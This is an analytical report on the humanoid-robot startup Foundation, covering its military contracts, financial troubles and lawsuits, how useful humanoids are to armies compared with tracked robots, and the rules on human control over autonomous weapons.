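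In February, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported that NBC Bay Area had found at least $18 million in military contracts in federal data, more than five times what Focal News later found for Boardwalk. The two counts could agree only if NBC used maximum values much higher than the sums in Focal News' total, or included a partner's awards.

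Foundation could also earn part of the Navy's money as a subcontractor. The IHMC contract includes a subcontracting plan, so the institute may have expected to pass on some of the work. USAspending lists no subcontracts under it, but prime contractors sometimes report these late, so Boardwalk may have one that is not yet public. For Foundation to get $24 million this way, the institute would have to pass on nearly the whole contract, and the Navy would first have to fund it.

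The contract's listed term ended on August 20, 2026, and the record was last updated in December 2025. Unless the Navy has since extended the contract or added money, about $23.6 million of the maximum will go unspent.

Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026) summarises another explanation, which CNBC's sources gave in November. They said the contracts had come with Foundation's purchase of Boardwalk in late 2024. This fits Boardwalk's older awards, but not the IHMC contract, which the Navy signed more than seven months after the purchase. Wilkins combined the two explanations and wrote that Foundation had a $24 million contract "in place" as a result of the acquisition.

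### Research money and orders for robots

Boardwalk's known awards are small. The Army paid it $111,359 for a study that ran from October 2020 to October 2021, according to Inknowvation's *SupplyBot*. The company proposed a humanoid that could resupply soldiers in places ground vehicles cannot reach. NASA awarded it $156,499 in 2023 for *Handler*, software to help a robot recognise an object and plan how to grasp it. The Next Web reports an Air Force award of about $1.8 million. If that award is one of the four contracts, it accounts for more than half of the $3.22 million.

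The Army study shows where some of the Phantom's technology came from, since Foundation built the MK-1 on Boardwalk's robot Alex, according to CNBC. The study ended two and a half years before Foundation existed, so it can't show what the Army thinks of the Phantom.

Several of these awards come from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that funds small companies in phases. Phase I tests whether an idea is feasible and Phase II develops it. In Phase III, an agency can continue the work without a new competition, using money from outside the programme. The Next Web reports that Foundation's contracts include a Phase III designation. This makes it easier for an agency to buy from the company, but the agency still has to want the robots and find the money. The Next Web therefore overstates the designation somewhat when it says that it makes Foundation an approved military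 vendor.

Under a research contract, the government pays for engineers' time, tests, reports and perhaps a prototype. An order for robots specifies the number of units, the price, the delivery date and the tests the robots must pass. The IHMC award is for applied research, and the Navy reimburses the institute's costs but pays it no profit.

At Foundation's defence price of $300,000, $3.22 million would buy ten robots and $24 million would buy 80. A factory making 5,000 a year could build those 80 in about six days. So even if the claim were accurate, the Pentagon's money would not justify the factories Foundation announced in July.

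### Eric Trump's role

Eric Trump is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser, so he could profit if the company wins government work. After he promoted the contracts on Fox Business, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called them "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "a cash machine for Trump's kids". Hoodline reports that House Democrats asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to review contracting tied to the president's family.

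According to Economy Media, a spokesperson for Eric Trump told the Financial Times that Trump has "no involvement" in the company's management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work. This is hard to reconcile with his title of chief strategy adviser. It may still be true of the contracts, since praising a contract on television doesn't mean he helped to win it.

The public records contain no evidence that he influenced an award. The Army and NASA made their awards before Foundation existed. The IHMC contract is a little less clear, since the Navy signed it during Donald Trump's second term. But the recipient is a nonprofit that Foundation does not own, and HigherGov, a service that summarises contract data, traces the award to an open call from fiscal year 2024, which ended before that term began.

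HigherGov lists 99 bids for the contract. These were probably not all offers to build a humanoid, because researchers answering an open call of this kind propose their own projects on many subjects.

The records list the agency, the recipient, the sum and the type of competition, but not who contacted whom. To find that out, an inspector general could obtain emails and interview officials. The Phase III work would be the natural place to start, because there would be no rival bids to compare it with.

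Warren's concern applies more strongly to contracts that Foundation has yet to win. NBC Bay Area reports that the company has talked with the administration about arming its robots, and Wilkins reports that it has talked with the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the Mexican border. The main US conflict-of-interest statute would not resolve her concern, because it exempts the president and, for other officials, counts the financial interests of a spouse or minor child but not those of an adult child.

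### Production plans and documented output

Foundation's factory plans depend much more on private investors than on the Pentagon. The plans changed often, and output stayed far below every planned level.

| When the company gave the plan | Plan | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10,000 to 20,000 robots a year by the end of 2026 | Fewer than 200 built in 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | 10,000 robots in 2026, 50,000 by the end of 2027 | Fewer than 200 built in 2026 |
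| July 2026 | A factory for 5,000 a year, opening in October | No public sign that it opened |
| July 2026 | Work on a factory for 50,000 a year from early 2027 | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | First production of the MK-2 in early 2027 | Not yet due |

The figure of fewer than 200 robots comes from a single unnamed source. Maxwell compared it with the top of Foundation's 2025 forecast and found that the company had built less than 1% of that number. A court case supports a figure of this size. In 2025 Foundation ordered components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, for a planned 100 robots.

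The company would have to increase production more than 25-fold, from fewer than 200 robots a year to 5,000, to meet even the lowest of its targets. By December, Focal News was giving 2027 as the date for the 5,000 robots, so the factory planned for October had probably not opened.

The Baro order also gives a rough idea of the cost. Foundation commissioned $2.2 million of components, or $22,000 per robot if the order covered all 100. One supplier's parts would then have cost more than the $20,000 Pathak expects a whole robot to cost in the long run. For 5,000 robots, the same parts would cost $110 million. Pathak says the MK-2's simpler design halves the cost of materials. That would reduce the total to $55 million, still well above the roughly $21 million that The Next Web says Foundation had raised by spring.

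### How the money ran out

Foundation was trying to close that gap with a funding round. According to CNBC, its efforts to raise hundreds of millions of dollars went back to January or earlier, and the deal would have valued the company at $3 billion. Prospective investors worried about how Pathak ran the company, partly because he was its only director.

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, may have added to their doubts. When it collapsed in 2024, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million in deposits. The federal consumer-finance regulator later sued Synapse, which led to a $55 million relief fund. Pathak blames Synapse's partner bank, Evolve Bank & Trust, and Evolve blames Synapse. As of November 2026, prosecutors had not charged Pathak.

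In August 2026, Foundation did not have enough cash for its payroll. Employees were paid about two days late, after an existing investor made a bridge loan to keep the company going until its next funding round. No similar funding arrived in time for the October 30 payday, and two weeks later the company still had not paid its staff.

The employees then learned from a memo on the evening of Friday, November 20, that their health cover had ended retroactively to October, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026). Anyone who had seen a doctor in the meantime could face a bill they had expected their insurance to pay. Foundation offered them temporary cover for November under COBRA, a federal law that lets workers keep a group health plan by paying the premiums themselves. It promised to refund the premiums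 and said it was moving to a new provider.

Foundation blamed Rippling, which administered its payroll and benefits. Rippling disagreed and pointed to clients that cannot meet their own payroll and benefits obligations. The two accounts differ mostly over who was at fault, because Foundation's memo also dated its last pay run through Rippling to October.

A spokesperson confirmed that three payrolls had been delayed, but said the company had paid two of them by December 8 and promised that all employees would eventually be paid. Foundation has about 80 employees. If each costs $15,000 a month, an assumed figure for a San Francisco engineering company, it needs about $1.2 million a month for staff alone.

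### The $4.6 million loan

Foundation lent Pathak $4.6 million, enough to pay the staff for almost four months at that rate. He used the loan to buy a waterfront home in Sausalito, across the bay from San Francisco.

Reports differ on the date of the loan. Economy Media's summary of CNBC's first report puts it in 2024. Focal News, citing court documents, writes that Pathak authorised it in August 2025, when he was the only board member. *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the year 2025 to a later CNBC report.

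The loan was almost certainly made in August 2025. Property records show that a company controlled by Pathak bought the house for $4.6 million in October 2025. A loan in 2024 would have left the money unused for most of a year and taken more than 40% of the $11 million Foundation raised in its first funding round.

Neither side denies that Pathak borrowed the money. LeBlanc alleges that the company didn't disclose the loan to investors or mention it when raising funds. Foundation's lawyers say the loan was legal and that investors knew of it. Both accounts could be partly true if Pathak told some existing investors but not the new ones he was asking for money. The lawyers could show which investors knew, and when, by producing the messages or documents that disclosed the loan.

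Pathak called it a short-term loan. He told employees that the house had nothing to do with the company's current problems, that he had put his own money into Foundation, and that he took only a nominal salary. He may be right that the company would have run short anyway, since $4.6 million is a small part of what it needed to build thousands of robots. But a repayment in October would probably have covered the payroll Foundation missed. Because Pathak was the only director, nobody independent had to approve the loan or could insist on its repayment.

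### The dispute with LeBlanc

Pathak dismissed LeBlanc, Foundation's president, on November 25. According to LeBlanc's complaint, the company cited "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" as the grounds. LeBlanc denies the allegations. He sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court on December 2 for wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages.

LeBlanc says he had raised the missed payroll and the house with the board, pressed Pathak to repay the loan, and asked the company's in-house lawyer for the loan documents. He alleges that Pathak fired him in retaliation. In the complaint, he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges that Pathak treats the company's money as his own. LeBlanc also alleges that the dismissal put his shares in the company at risk, so he has a financial reason to contest it.

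Foundation's lawyers accuse LeBlanc of using the company's money and employees to promote himself, his new book and a competing robotics company he founded. They cite more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 for flights and $12,384 for an Airbnb stay. They also allege he charged $1.4 million without itemised receipts or a documented business purpose.

Flights and lodging can be ordinary expenses for a president who is selling robots to armies, and a missing receipt does not prove theft. The allegation about a competing company is potentially more serious because executives generally owe loyalty to their employer. Foundation's emails and accounts should show whether its staff worked on LeBlanc's other business.

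The two sides also disagree about whether Pathak had the power to fire LeBlanc. LeBlanc argues that his removal required a unanimous vote of a board that included him. Pathak's lawyers say the dismissal was legally justified. CNBC reported on November 14 that Pathak was the only director. That would undermine LeBlanc's argument unless the report was wrong or the board changed in the following 11 days. The company's board minutes and founders' agreements could settle this part of the case quickly.

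Maxwell's article describes only LeBlanc's lawsuit and the company's allegations in response, although its headline says the founders are suing each other. No report published up to December 8 identifies a countersuit. In its December 7 release, Foundation Future Industries says it is "confident in its defense" and attributes the dismissal to an internal investigation. No court has ruled on either side's allegations.

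The release also shows Foundation trying to answer its critics. Dmitriy Chebotarev, who heads Foundation's largest investor, Vosht Capital, joined the board. So did Richie Mathews, an executive at the company Joy, who will oversee finance and look for a permanent chief financial officer. Mathews said Foundation would add independent directors. Chebotarev said the board was unified behind Pathak. Chebotarev has money at stake, which gives his opinion weight but also means he needs the company to look stable.

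### Unpaid suppliers and a departing engineer

LeBlanc alleges in the complaint against Foundation that the company owes suppliers and other creditors around $7 million. Baro Studio's case supports part of that claim. Baro sued in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2026, the month of the first payroll shortfall, for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, more than half the value of the components Foundation had ordered. The judge has ruled in Baro's favour, according to Focal News.

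Another case involves Brandon Shrewsbury, Foundation's former chief robotics engineer. The company dismissed him without cause in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options would have vested. In July 2026 he asked a court to send his claim for $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration.

In a text message from February, the company's then head of people apologised to Shrewsbury for the delay and said the payment was waiting for Pathak's approval. The message suggests that payments were slow six months before the August shortfall and that even routine ones depended on Pathak, though it does not prove that Foundation was already short of cash.

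### What this means for the MK-2 and its AMD processors

AMD's chips are unlikely to delay the MK-2. AMD expected volume production of the X100 in the last quarter of 2026, in time for Foundation's planned start in early 2027, and a small robot maker needs only a few hundred. Paying for the rest of the robot is harder. A supplier that has waited a year for its money, or has seen another supplier go to court, will probably ask for payment before shipping motors or castings.

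The company also needed its engineers, who still had to adapt the Phantom's software to AMD's chips and finish the robot's hand control and Cortex II. Engineers who go a month without pay can easily find other jobs, and a replacement would need months to learn the robot.

The December release announced no new funding. Mathews listed finishing the 2027 financial plan among his tasks, so Foundation had announced production for early 2027 before its board had agreed how to pay for it.

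A small batch of MK-2s in 2027 is still plausible. Foundation appears to have built between 100 and 200 robots in 2026 on little money, its largest investor has joined the board, and the company had started to catch up on wages. Building 5,000 robots in 2027 would require a large funding round early in the year, and investors had been turning down or delaying one since January 2026, before the missed payrolls and lawsuits became public.

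An army or mining company that bought one of the first robots would also depend on Foundation for spare joints, repairs and software updates. If Foundation failed, the AMD processor would keep working, but the customer might have nobody to fix the rest of the robot.

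## Whether armies need robots with a human shape

Even with its finances in order, Foundation would have to persuade armies to buy humanoids instead of the wheeled, tracked and flying robots they already use. Those robots are much cheaper, and Ukrainian units rely on them every day. The case for a Phantom depends on jobs that those robots do badly or can't do at all.

### Stairs, doors and tools

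Stairs, doors, corridors, ladders, valves, vehicle cabs and hand tools are sized for people, so a robot with human proportions could use them as they are. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* lists much the same advantages but calls them theoretical.

On a staircase with steps 17 cm high and 28 cm deep, the edges of neighbouring steps are √(17² + 28²) ≈ 33 cm apart. A tracked robot climbs smoothly only if it always rests on at least two edges, so it needs about 66 cm of track on the stairs. Small tracked robots can be that long. A machine big enough to carry 300 kg of supplies is often too wide for the door and too long to turn on the landing, whereas a humanoid needs about as much room as a soldier.

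In *Terminator*, Pathak and Koetsier discussed military jobs ranging from logistics to being the "first body in" when soldiers break into a building. A small drone or a robot dog can also go in first and look around. The humanoid has an advantage only if it must then move furniture, turn a valve or drag someone out.

Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, told Reuters that a robot becomes expendable if losing it saves a human life (Baptista, 2026). That is a good argument for military robots of any shape, especially the cheapest ones.

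Supporters also argue that one humanoid could do many jobs. By mid-2026, Ukraine's forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through a state marketplace, according to Euromaidan Press. That is about $11,400 each. A Phantom would have to replace about 26 of them to justify a price of $300,000, but only two at Foundation's long-term target of $20,000.

The jobs would also have to come at different times, because one robot can't fetch ammunition and guard a door at once. The argument is therefore strongest on a ship or at a small outpost, which has little room for several machines that mostly stand idle.

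### Balance, energy and hands

A tracked robot stays upright with its motors off. If it is 1 metre wide and its centre of mass is 40 cm above the ground, it tips sideways only on a slope steeper than arctan(50 / 40), or about 51 degrees. A standing humanoid with its centre of mass 95 cm above the ground and 12 cm behind its toes starts to topple at a forward lean of arctan(12 / 95), or about 7 degrees, unless it takes a step. In mud or rubble, the ground where it has to step may not hold its weight.

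Walia (2026), a robotics researcher, disagrees in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that mechanics are still the main obstacle, and considers the problems of motors, sensors and two-legged balance "largely solved". In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It ran on a flat track and carried nothing, and robots at the same games fell. The sprint supports Walia's view by showing that motors can be powerful enough and balance control fast enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a humanoid could carry a crate through shell craters for four hours.

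Energy is a bigger problem for jobs that involve waiting. Ukraine wants humanoids partly to help troops hold positions, according to Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military* (2026). Foundation gives the MK-2's battery life as four to six hours, so a robot on guard around the clock would need four to six charges a day. A tracked robot only has to power its sensors and radio while parked. If those drew 50 watts, a 3 kilowatt-hour battery would last 60 hours. A humanoid could save energy by sitting down, but it would then lose the height and mobility that justify its legs.

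The human shape is useful mainly for handling things, so slow hands reduce its value. The MK-1 had not finished loading mortar shells after 15 minutes. Robert Griffin, who leads development of IHMC's Alex humanoid, still describes human speed as a goal in Local Pulse's *Meet Alex, IHMC's next generation humanoid robot* (2025).

Politis' *Robot Soldiers* suggests that drones and tracked, wheeled or four-legged robots may also be easier to repair than humanoids. A basic tracked robot can drive and steer with two motors, while the MK-1 has 19 degrees of freedom in its upper body alone.

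Radio links are a problem for every ground robot. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, has warned that terrain, buildings and trees interrupt ground robots' control signals much more often than those of aerial drones. A humanoid can balance using its own computer, so Euromaidan Press probably overstates the problem when it argues that this applies doubly to a robot on two legs. If the link failed, the robot would stay standing, but it would be a tall target and would keep using up its battery.

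### Moving supplies over rough ground

Carrying supplies is one of the first defence jobs Foundation proposes for the Phantom. Tracked robots already do this job in Ukraine. Units there use a well-known one, the TerMIT, made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, to deliver supplies and bring back the wounded.

| | Phantom MK-2, according to Foundation | TerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $300,000 | About $11,400, the average for Ukraine's marketplace purchases |
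| Maximum load | 91 kg | About 300 kg |
| Running time | 4 to 6 hours | About 4 hours at 5 km/h, from an advertised range of roughly 20 km |
| Price per kilogram of load | About $3,300 | About $38 |

The average price covers many models, so a TerMIT may cost more. Even at three times the average, it would cost $114 per kilogram of load, about one twenty-ninth as much as the Phantom.

Suppose a unit 3 km away, across fields and craters, needs 300 kg of water and ammunition. At 5 km/h, a round trip takes 72 minutes. The TerMIT can deliver everything in one trip, while an MK-2 carrying its maximum load of 91 kg needs four, which take almost five hours. The MK-2 runs for 4 to 6 hours, so it may have to recharge before it finishes. It also might not be able to carry 91 kg over such ground.

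Russian drones attack supply vehicles, and the resulting losses widen the cost gap between the Phantom and the tracked robot. If the army lost a robot on one trip in ten, losses would average $30,000 per trip for the Phantom and $1,140 for the tracked robot, or about $330 and $3.80 per kilogram carried. Even if the Phantom's price fell to $20,000, its losses would cost almost six times as much per kilogram as the tracked robot's.

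Humanoid robots compete with heavy multicopter drones as well as with wheeled and tracked vehicles. In Ukraine, these drones can drop 10 to 15 kg at a position without crossing the ground. That load is small, but it is often enough to supply a few soldiers with water, batteries or medicine.

The human shape becomes useful when the route ends inside a building. If the soldiers are on the third floor, the TerMIT can bring 300 kg only as far as the entrance, so its price per kilogram no longer matters. A humanoid could carry the supplies up in several trips if it can climb stairs with a load. It may be cheapest to use both, with the tracked robot crossing the 3 km and the humanoid covering the last 30 metres.

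Four-legged robots are an alternative for those last metres. Boston Dynamics' Spot can climb stairs and, with an optional arm, open doors. A humanoid should do better where the job takes two hands, a long reach or a heavy lift, such as moving a casualty down a stairwell. Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research made a distinction similar to Baptista's. She thought humanoids could become useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, but expected four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and logistics.

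Ships may be the best case for a human shape, since they have steep ladders, narrow hatches and firefighting equipment designed for human hands. In 2014 the US Navy's research office tested SAFFiR, a humanoid from Virginia Tech that sprayed a fire with a hose aboard a decommissioned ship. Driving a truck is a weaker case, because a kit that works the pedals and steering wheel can do the job without a humanoid in the cab.

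### The US Army's competition

The US Army has begun to test humanoids through xTechHumanoid, a prize competition it launched in August 2025. The competition aims to find prototypes that can work alongside soldiers and to assess the state of the technology (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes and a further $1.25 million for possible contracts. It was considering humanoids for roles including reconnaissance, logistics and bomb disposal, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026).

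The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on September 9 and 10, 2026. InternetUA lists the five winners:

- IHMC showed a humanoid robot, Alex.
- ACEs Group showed a power system that stores energy for humanoids.
- Hydroplane showed light, compact generators for places that are hard to resupply.
- RAS Labs showed fingertip sensors that detect pressure, shape and slipping.
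- Velocity Explorations showed software that turns a commander's intentions into specific actions for a robot.

TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that Alex has 29 joints and ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control. Its motors are backdrivable, so an outside force can turn them. When Alex hits something, the joint can give way instead of passing the whole shock to its gears.

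ETNews' *장병 대신 위험 임무* (2026) lists Alex at 85 kg, with a speed of at least 1.5 metres per second. The robot runs for more than two hours on a battery and can handle at least 15 kg continuously. At 15 kg per trip, it would need 20 round trips to deliver the 300 kg in the supply example, which would take 24 hours of walking at 5 km/h.

IHMC's Alex is also a useful check on Foundation's figures. The Phantom is related to it through Boardwalk's robot, also named Alex, yet Foundation's maximum load for the MK-2 is six times what IHMC's Alex handles continuously. The numbers could both be right, since a maximum is always higher than a working load, but an army planning supply runs needs to know the working load.

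Foundation was not among the winners. The entry rules excluded companies already under government contract for related work, which might have kept Foundation out. But the Army must have read that rule narrowly, because IHMC held its Navy contract for a humanoid when entries closed in October 2025.

Four of the five winners supplied parts, partly because of the rules. The Army had planned to reward up to three subsystems and up to two complete humanoids, but it chose four subsystems and one humanoid. The judges may have found only one complete robot good enough, or they may have valued a fourth subsystem more than a second humanoid.

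Two of the competition's winners work on power and one works on touch. These areas match two of the MK-1's worst faults, its missing battery and its weak, clumsy hands. The group that ran the competition with the Army plans to use the results to work on power and energy limits, according to Sun Media's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家* (2026). The Army still sees energy as an obstacle to using humanoids in the field, though Walia may be right that motors and balance have improved enormously.

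The Army treats other ground robots as something to buy soon. *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions* (Kent, 2025) describes a separate competition for "mature, ready-to-deploy" systems, with $2 million in prizes, about four times the humanoid prize money. One winner, an unmanned ground vehicle from ABRIS DG, gained access to a ten-year contract through an Army marketplace, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* (2026). Access doesn't guarantee orders, but it lets units buy the vehicle.

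The first regular military jobs for humanoids could be in workshops. The US military held a maintenance conference during the Quantico demonstration, and one aim of NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* is to match humanoids to work in logistics, manufacturing and maintenance. A repair depot has flat floors, power sockets and tools made for human hands, so most objections to battlefield humanoids matter much less there.

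### China's research and plans

In September 2026, Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents for Reuters, including procurement notices, academic papers, patents and company materials. The documents show that China's military research on humanoids sped up in 2025 and 2026. Reuters found no evidence that an operational unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had an armed humanoid.

The most ambitious document is an August 2025 paper by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology. They modelled an assault on an occupied building in which two teams of soldiers, with six robots divided between them, cleared it room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, so even this plan doesn't depend on the human shape. The researchers based the model on equipment they expected to be available in five to ten years.

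The purchases are much smaller. The PLA sought to buy one humanoid in May 2025 and a system for perception and dexterous handling that September. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone filled either order. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000, the price of one defence Phantom, for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids. Like the American prizes, these requests suggest that humanoids' hands, perception and training still need work.

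In August 2026, the state-owned arms company Norinco described Fuxi, a full-size humanoid for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance. An operator can control it remotely. On December 3, *Robot Soldiers In The Making* (Sruti, 2026) reported that China had unveiled a humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work, but an unveiling is not evidence that soldiers use the robot.

China could still move quickly from research to use, because its manufacturers accounted for about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. The PLA can draw on that industry and wait for prices to fall. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences has written that widespread military use would require technical breakthroughs and cheaper mass production. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Baptista he didn't consider humanoids practical on the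 battlefield yet but thought they could be in five to ten years.

### Ukraine's ground robots and its grant plan

Ukraine has by far the most experience of using ground robots in combat, almost all of it with robots that don't have legs. Its wheeled and tracked robots carried out more than 66,000 missions between January and mid-July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (2026). That is more than 300 a day. The defence ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of the year, none of which walked on two legs. In April, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots.

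Even so, Ukraine's government wants to develop humanoids. In *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, argues that ground robots should be the next step in holding positions because drones have made the front so dangerous. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told a Ukrainian military outlet that developers would start with simple platforms and add functions gradually.

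The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*, the primary source, states that Brave1 "will also soon announce" competitions worth more than 100 million hryvnias in total. Several news reports, however, described the grant competition as already open. Humanoids are one of five priority areas, along with aerial buggies, defences against glide bombs, laser air defence and radars.

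Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* (2026) puts the grants' total at over $2.4 million. If the money were split equally, humanoids would get about $480,000, enough to buy one Phantom at Foundation's defence price or 42 ground robots of the kind Ukraine already uses.

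## Who would control a humanoid robot's use of force

Ukraine wants humanoids to help troops hold positions, which usually means shooting at attackers. Foundation says a person will make the final decision about whom the robot shoots at and when, but Pathak has allowed exceptions that would change what kind of weapon the Phantom is.

### Foundation's policy on arming the Phantom

In November 2026 Foundation said it supports defence uses of its robots only if a human makes the final decision to use force, according to InternetUA. Its defence work currently centres on logistics, but the company does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

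Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*, which analyses Pathak's early 2025 interview with Asplund, describes the company's initial plan for defence work as maintenance and logistics, with no armed robots. Later, when Foundation was promoting a plan for 50,000 robots, Pathak called the Phantom the "first body in… and deadly", according to eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*. He added that people would control lethal decisions, as they do with drones.

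In June 2026 Pathak told the BBC that humans should be "in the loop", meaning that a person approves any lethal force before the robot acts. But Hiru News reports that he made exceptions for cases where firing autonomously might prevent a catastrophe, and considered human approval less critical in some other situations. In July he told WIRED that the company was exploring "kinetic things", meaning weapons. InternetUA's account of the November policy mentions no exceptions, so Foundation may have dropped them or left them out.

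Foundation has not explained how a Phantom would enforce human approval. Engineers can build an armed drone's missile-release circuit to require an operator's command. A humanoid, however, would fire an ordinary rifle with its finger, using much the same hand software it would use to squeeze a drill's trigger. Foundation would have to add a lock, such as an electronic one on the rifle that opens only when the operator sends a coded message. Without a lock, human control would depend on the AI model never producing that finger movement by mistake.

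### A Phantom with a jammed radio

Suppose a Phantom is mapping the ground floor of a building while an operator outside watches its camera feeds and chooses which rooms it enters. When the robot is 60 metres inside, an enemy jammer cuts the radio link. The robot's onboard computer keeps it balanced, but what it does next depends on a rule someone set before the mission.

If the rule is for the robot to stop when its operator can't see through its cameras or move it, the robot starts nothing new without a person. But it is still out of human control in a practical sense, and the enemy may capture it and its maps while it waits.

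If the robot is set to return when it loses its link, it follows its own map back towards the door. At 1 metre per second the walk takes a minute, and the link may recover sooner. The software chooses the path to a destination that a person chose in advance. If a wounded man is now lying in the corridor, the software has to detect him and get the robot past without stepping on him.

The robot could also continue, map the remaining rooms and bring the pictures back. The operator would then control it only through limits set beforehand, such as staying on the ground floor, touching nothing and leaving after ten minutes. This would be an unsupervised mission, and nobody has shown a Phantom completing one.

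To return or continue, the robot needs enough onboard computing power to recognise obstacles and plan a route. A processor like the X100 therefore lets a robot do more without a person, including getting out of danger. The same processor could also run software that picks people to shoot, and AMD's hardware does not determine which of these programs Foundation installs.

### When a robot becomes an autonomous weapon

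The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Navigation software doesn't meet this definition, however well it works, because it selects a route rather than a target.

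The processor's location also doesn't determine whether a weapon system is autonomous. A robot with no AI chip of its own would still be part of an autonomous weapon system if a distant server picked its targets and no person approved them.

If the Phantom in the example carried a rifle, its status would depend on what it could do with the weapon after losing the link:

| What the robot can do without a link | Autonomous weapon system? |
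|---|---|
| Walk and map, with the rifle locked | No |
| Fire only at one man the operator has already picked out | Generally no |
| Fire at anyone who matches a description, such as "carrying a rifle" | Yes |

Even the middle case is risky, because a man the operator picked out five minutes ago may since have surrendered, or someone else may be standing where he was. A careful designer would make each approval expire after a few seconds.

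A UN expert group has been working on a similar definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. An unarmed Phantom carrying crates is outside this definition because it has no weapon.

According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. He also distinguished a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses targets.

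Under Pathak's exceptions, a Phantom could fire without approval in an emergency. To do so, it would need software that can choose a target and shoot, and it would have that ability on every mission, even if nobody used it. On the chair's reading, Foundation would therefore be selling an autonomous weapon system, despite its general promise of human control.

At the same session, Turkey recorded its view that the text does not rule out autonomous navigation or self-protection within limits a human has authorised, and does not require constant direct control. Navigation is the simpler case. Self-protection could mean stepping behind a wall or shooting back, and shooting back would require the robot to select a target.

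### The Pentagon's tests and approvals

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets the American military's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version of January 25, 2023, cited in Sari (2026), does not ban autonomous weapons, but their designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role.

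The directive requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests have to show that the weapon does the following:

- It works as expected in the conditions where soldiers will use it.
- It completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator.
- It is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they cause, to a minimum.

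Jamming would be an obvious test for an armed Phantom. Engineers also have to retest a weapon after changing it, to check that the change hasn't weakened its safety features. This could slow down teaching the robot new tasks, which is one of Foundation's main selling points. If the company retrained Cortex II with 60 new demonstrations, the model's weights would change, and testers might have to check that a robot that had learned to carry a new crate still handled a rifle safely.

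Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before soldiers receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent, but the weapon must still pass a legal review.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode. A Phantom with Pathak's emergency exception would not qualify. Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, but not a robot guard that selects people as targets.

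The original 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets after losing communications. An armed Phantom that followed this rule could stop, return or continue mapping, but could fire, if at all, only at a target its operator had already selected.

These rules bind the Pentagon, not Foundation. They would apply to a Phantom that the US Army wanted to arm, while Ukraine or another foreign buyer would follow its own procedures. Any buyer would still have to follow the laws of war.

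### Distinguishing civilians from targets

Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. An attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirm that the object in front of the weapon is that target. A commander can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still check that the vehicle on the camera is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

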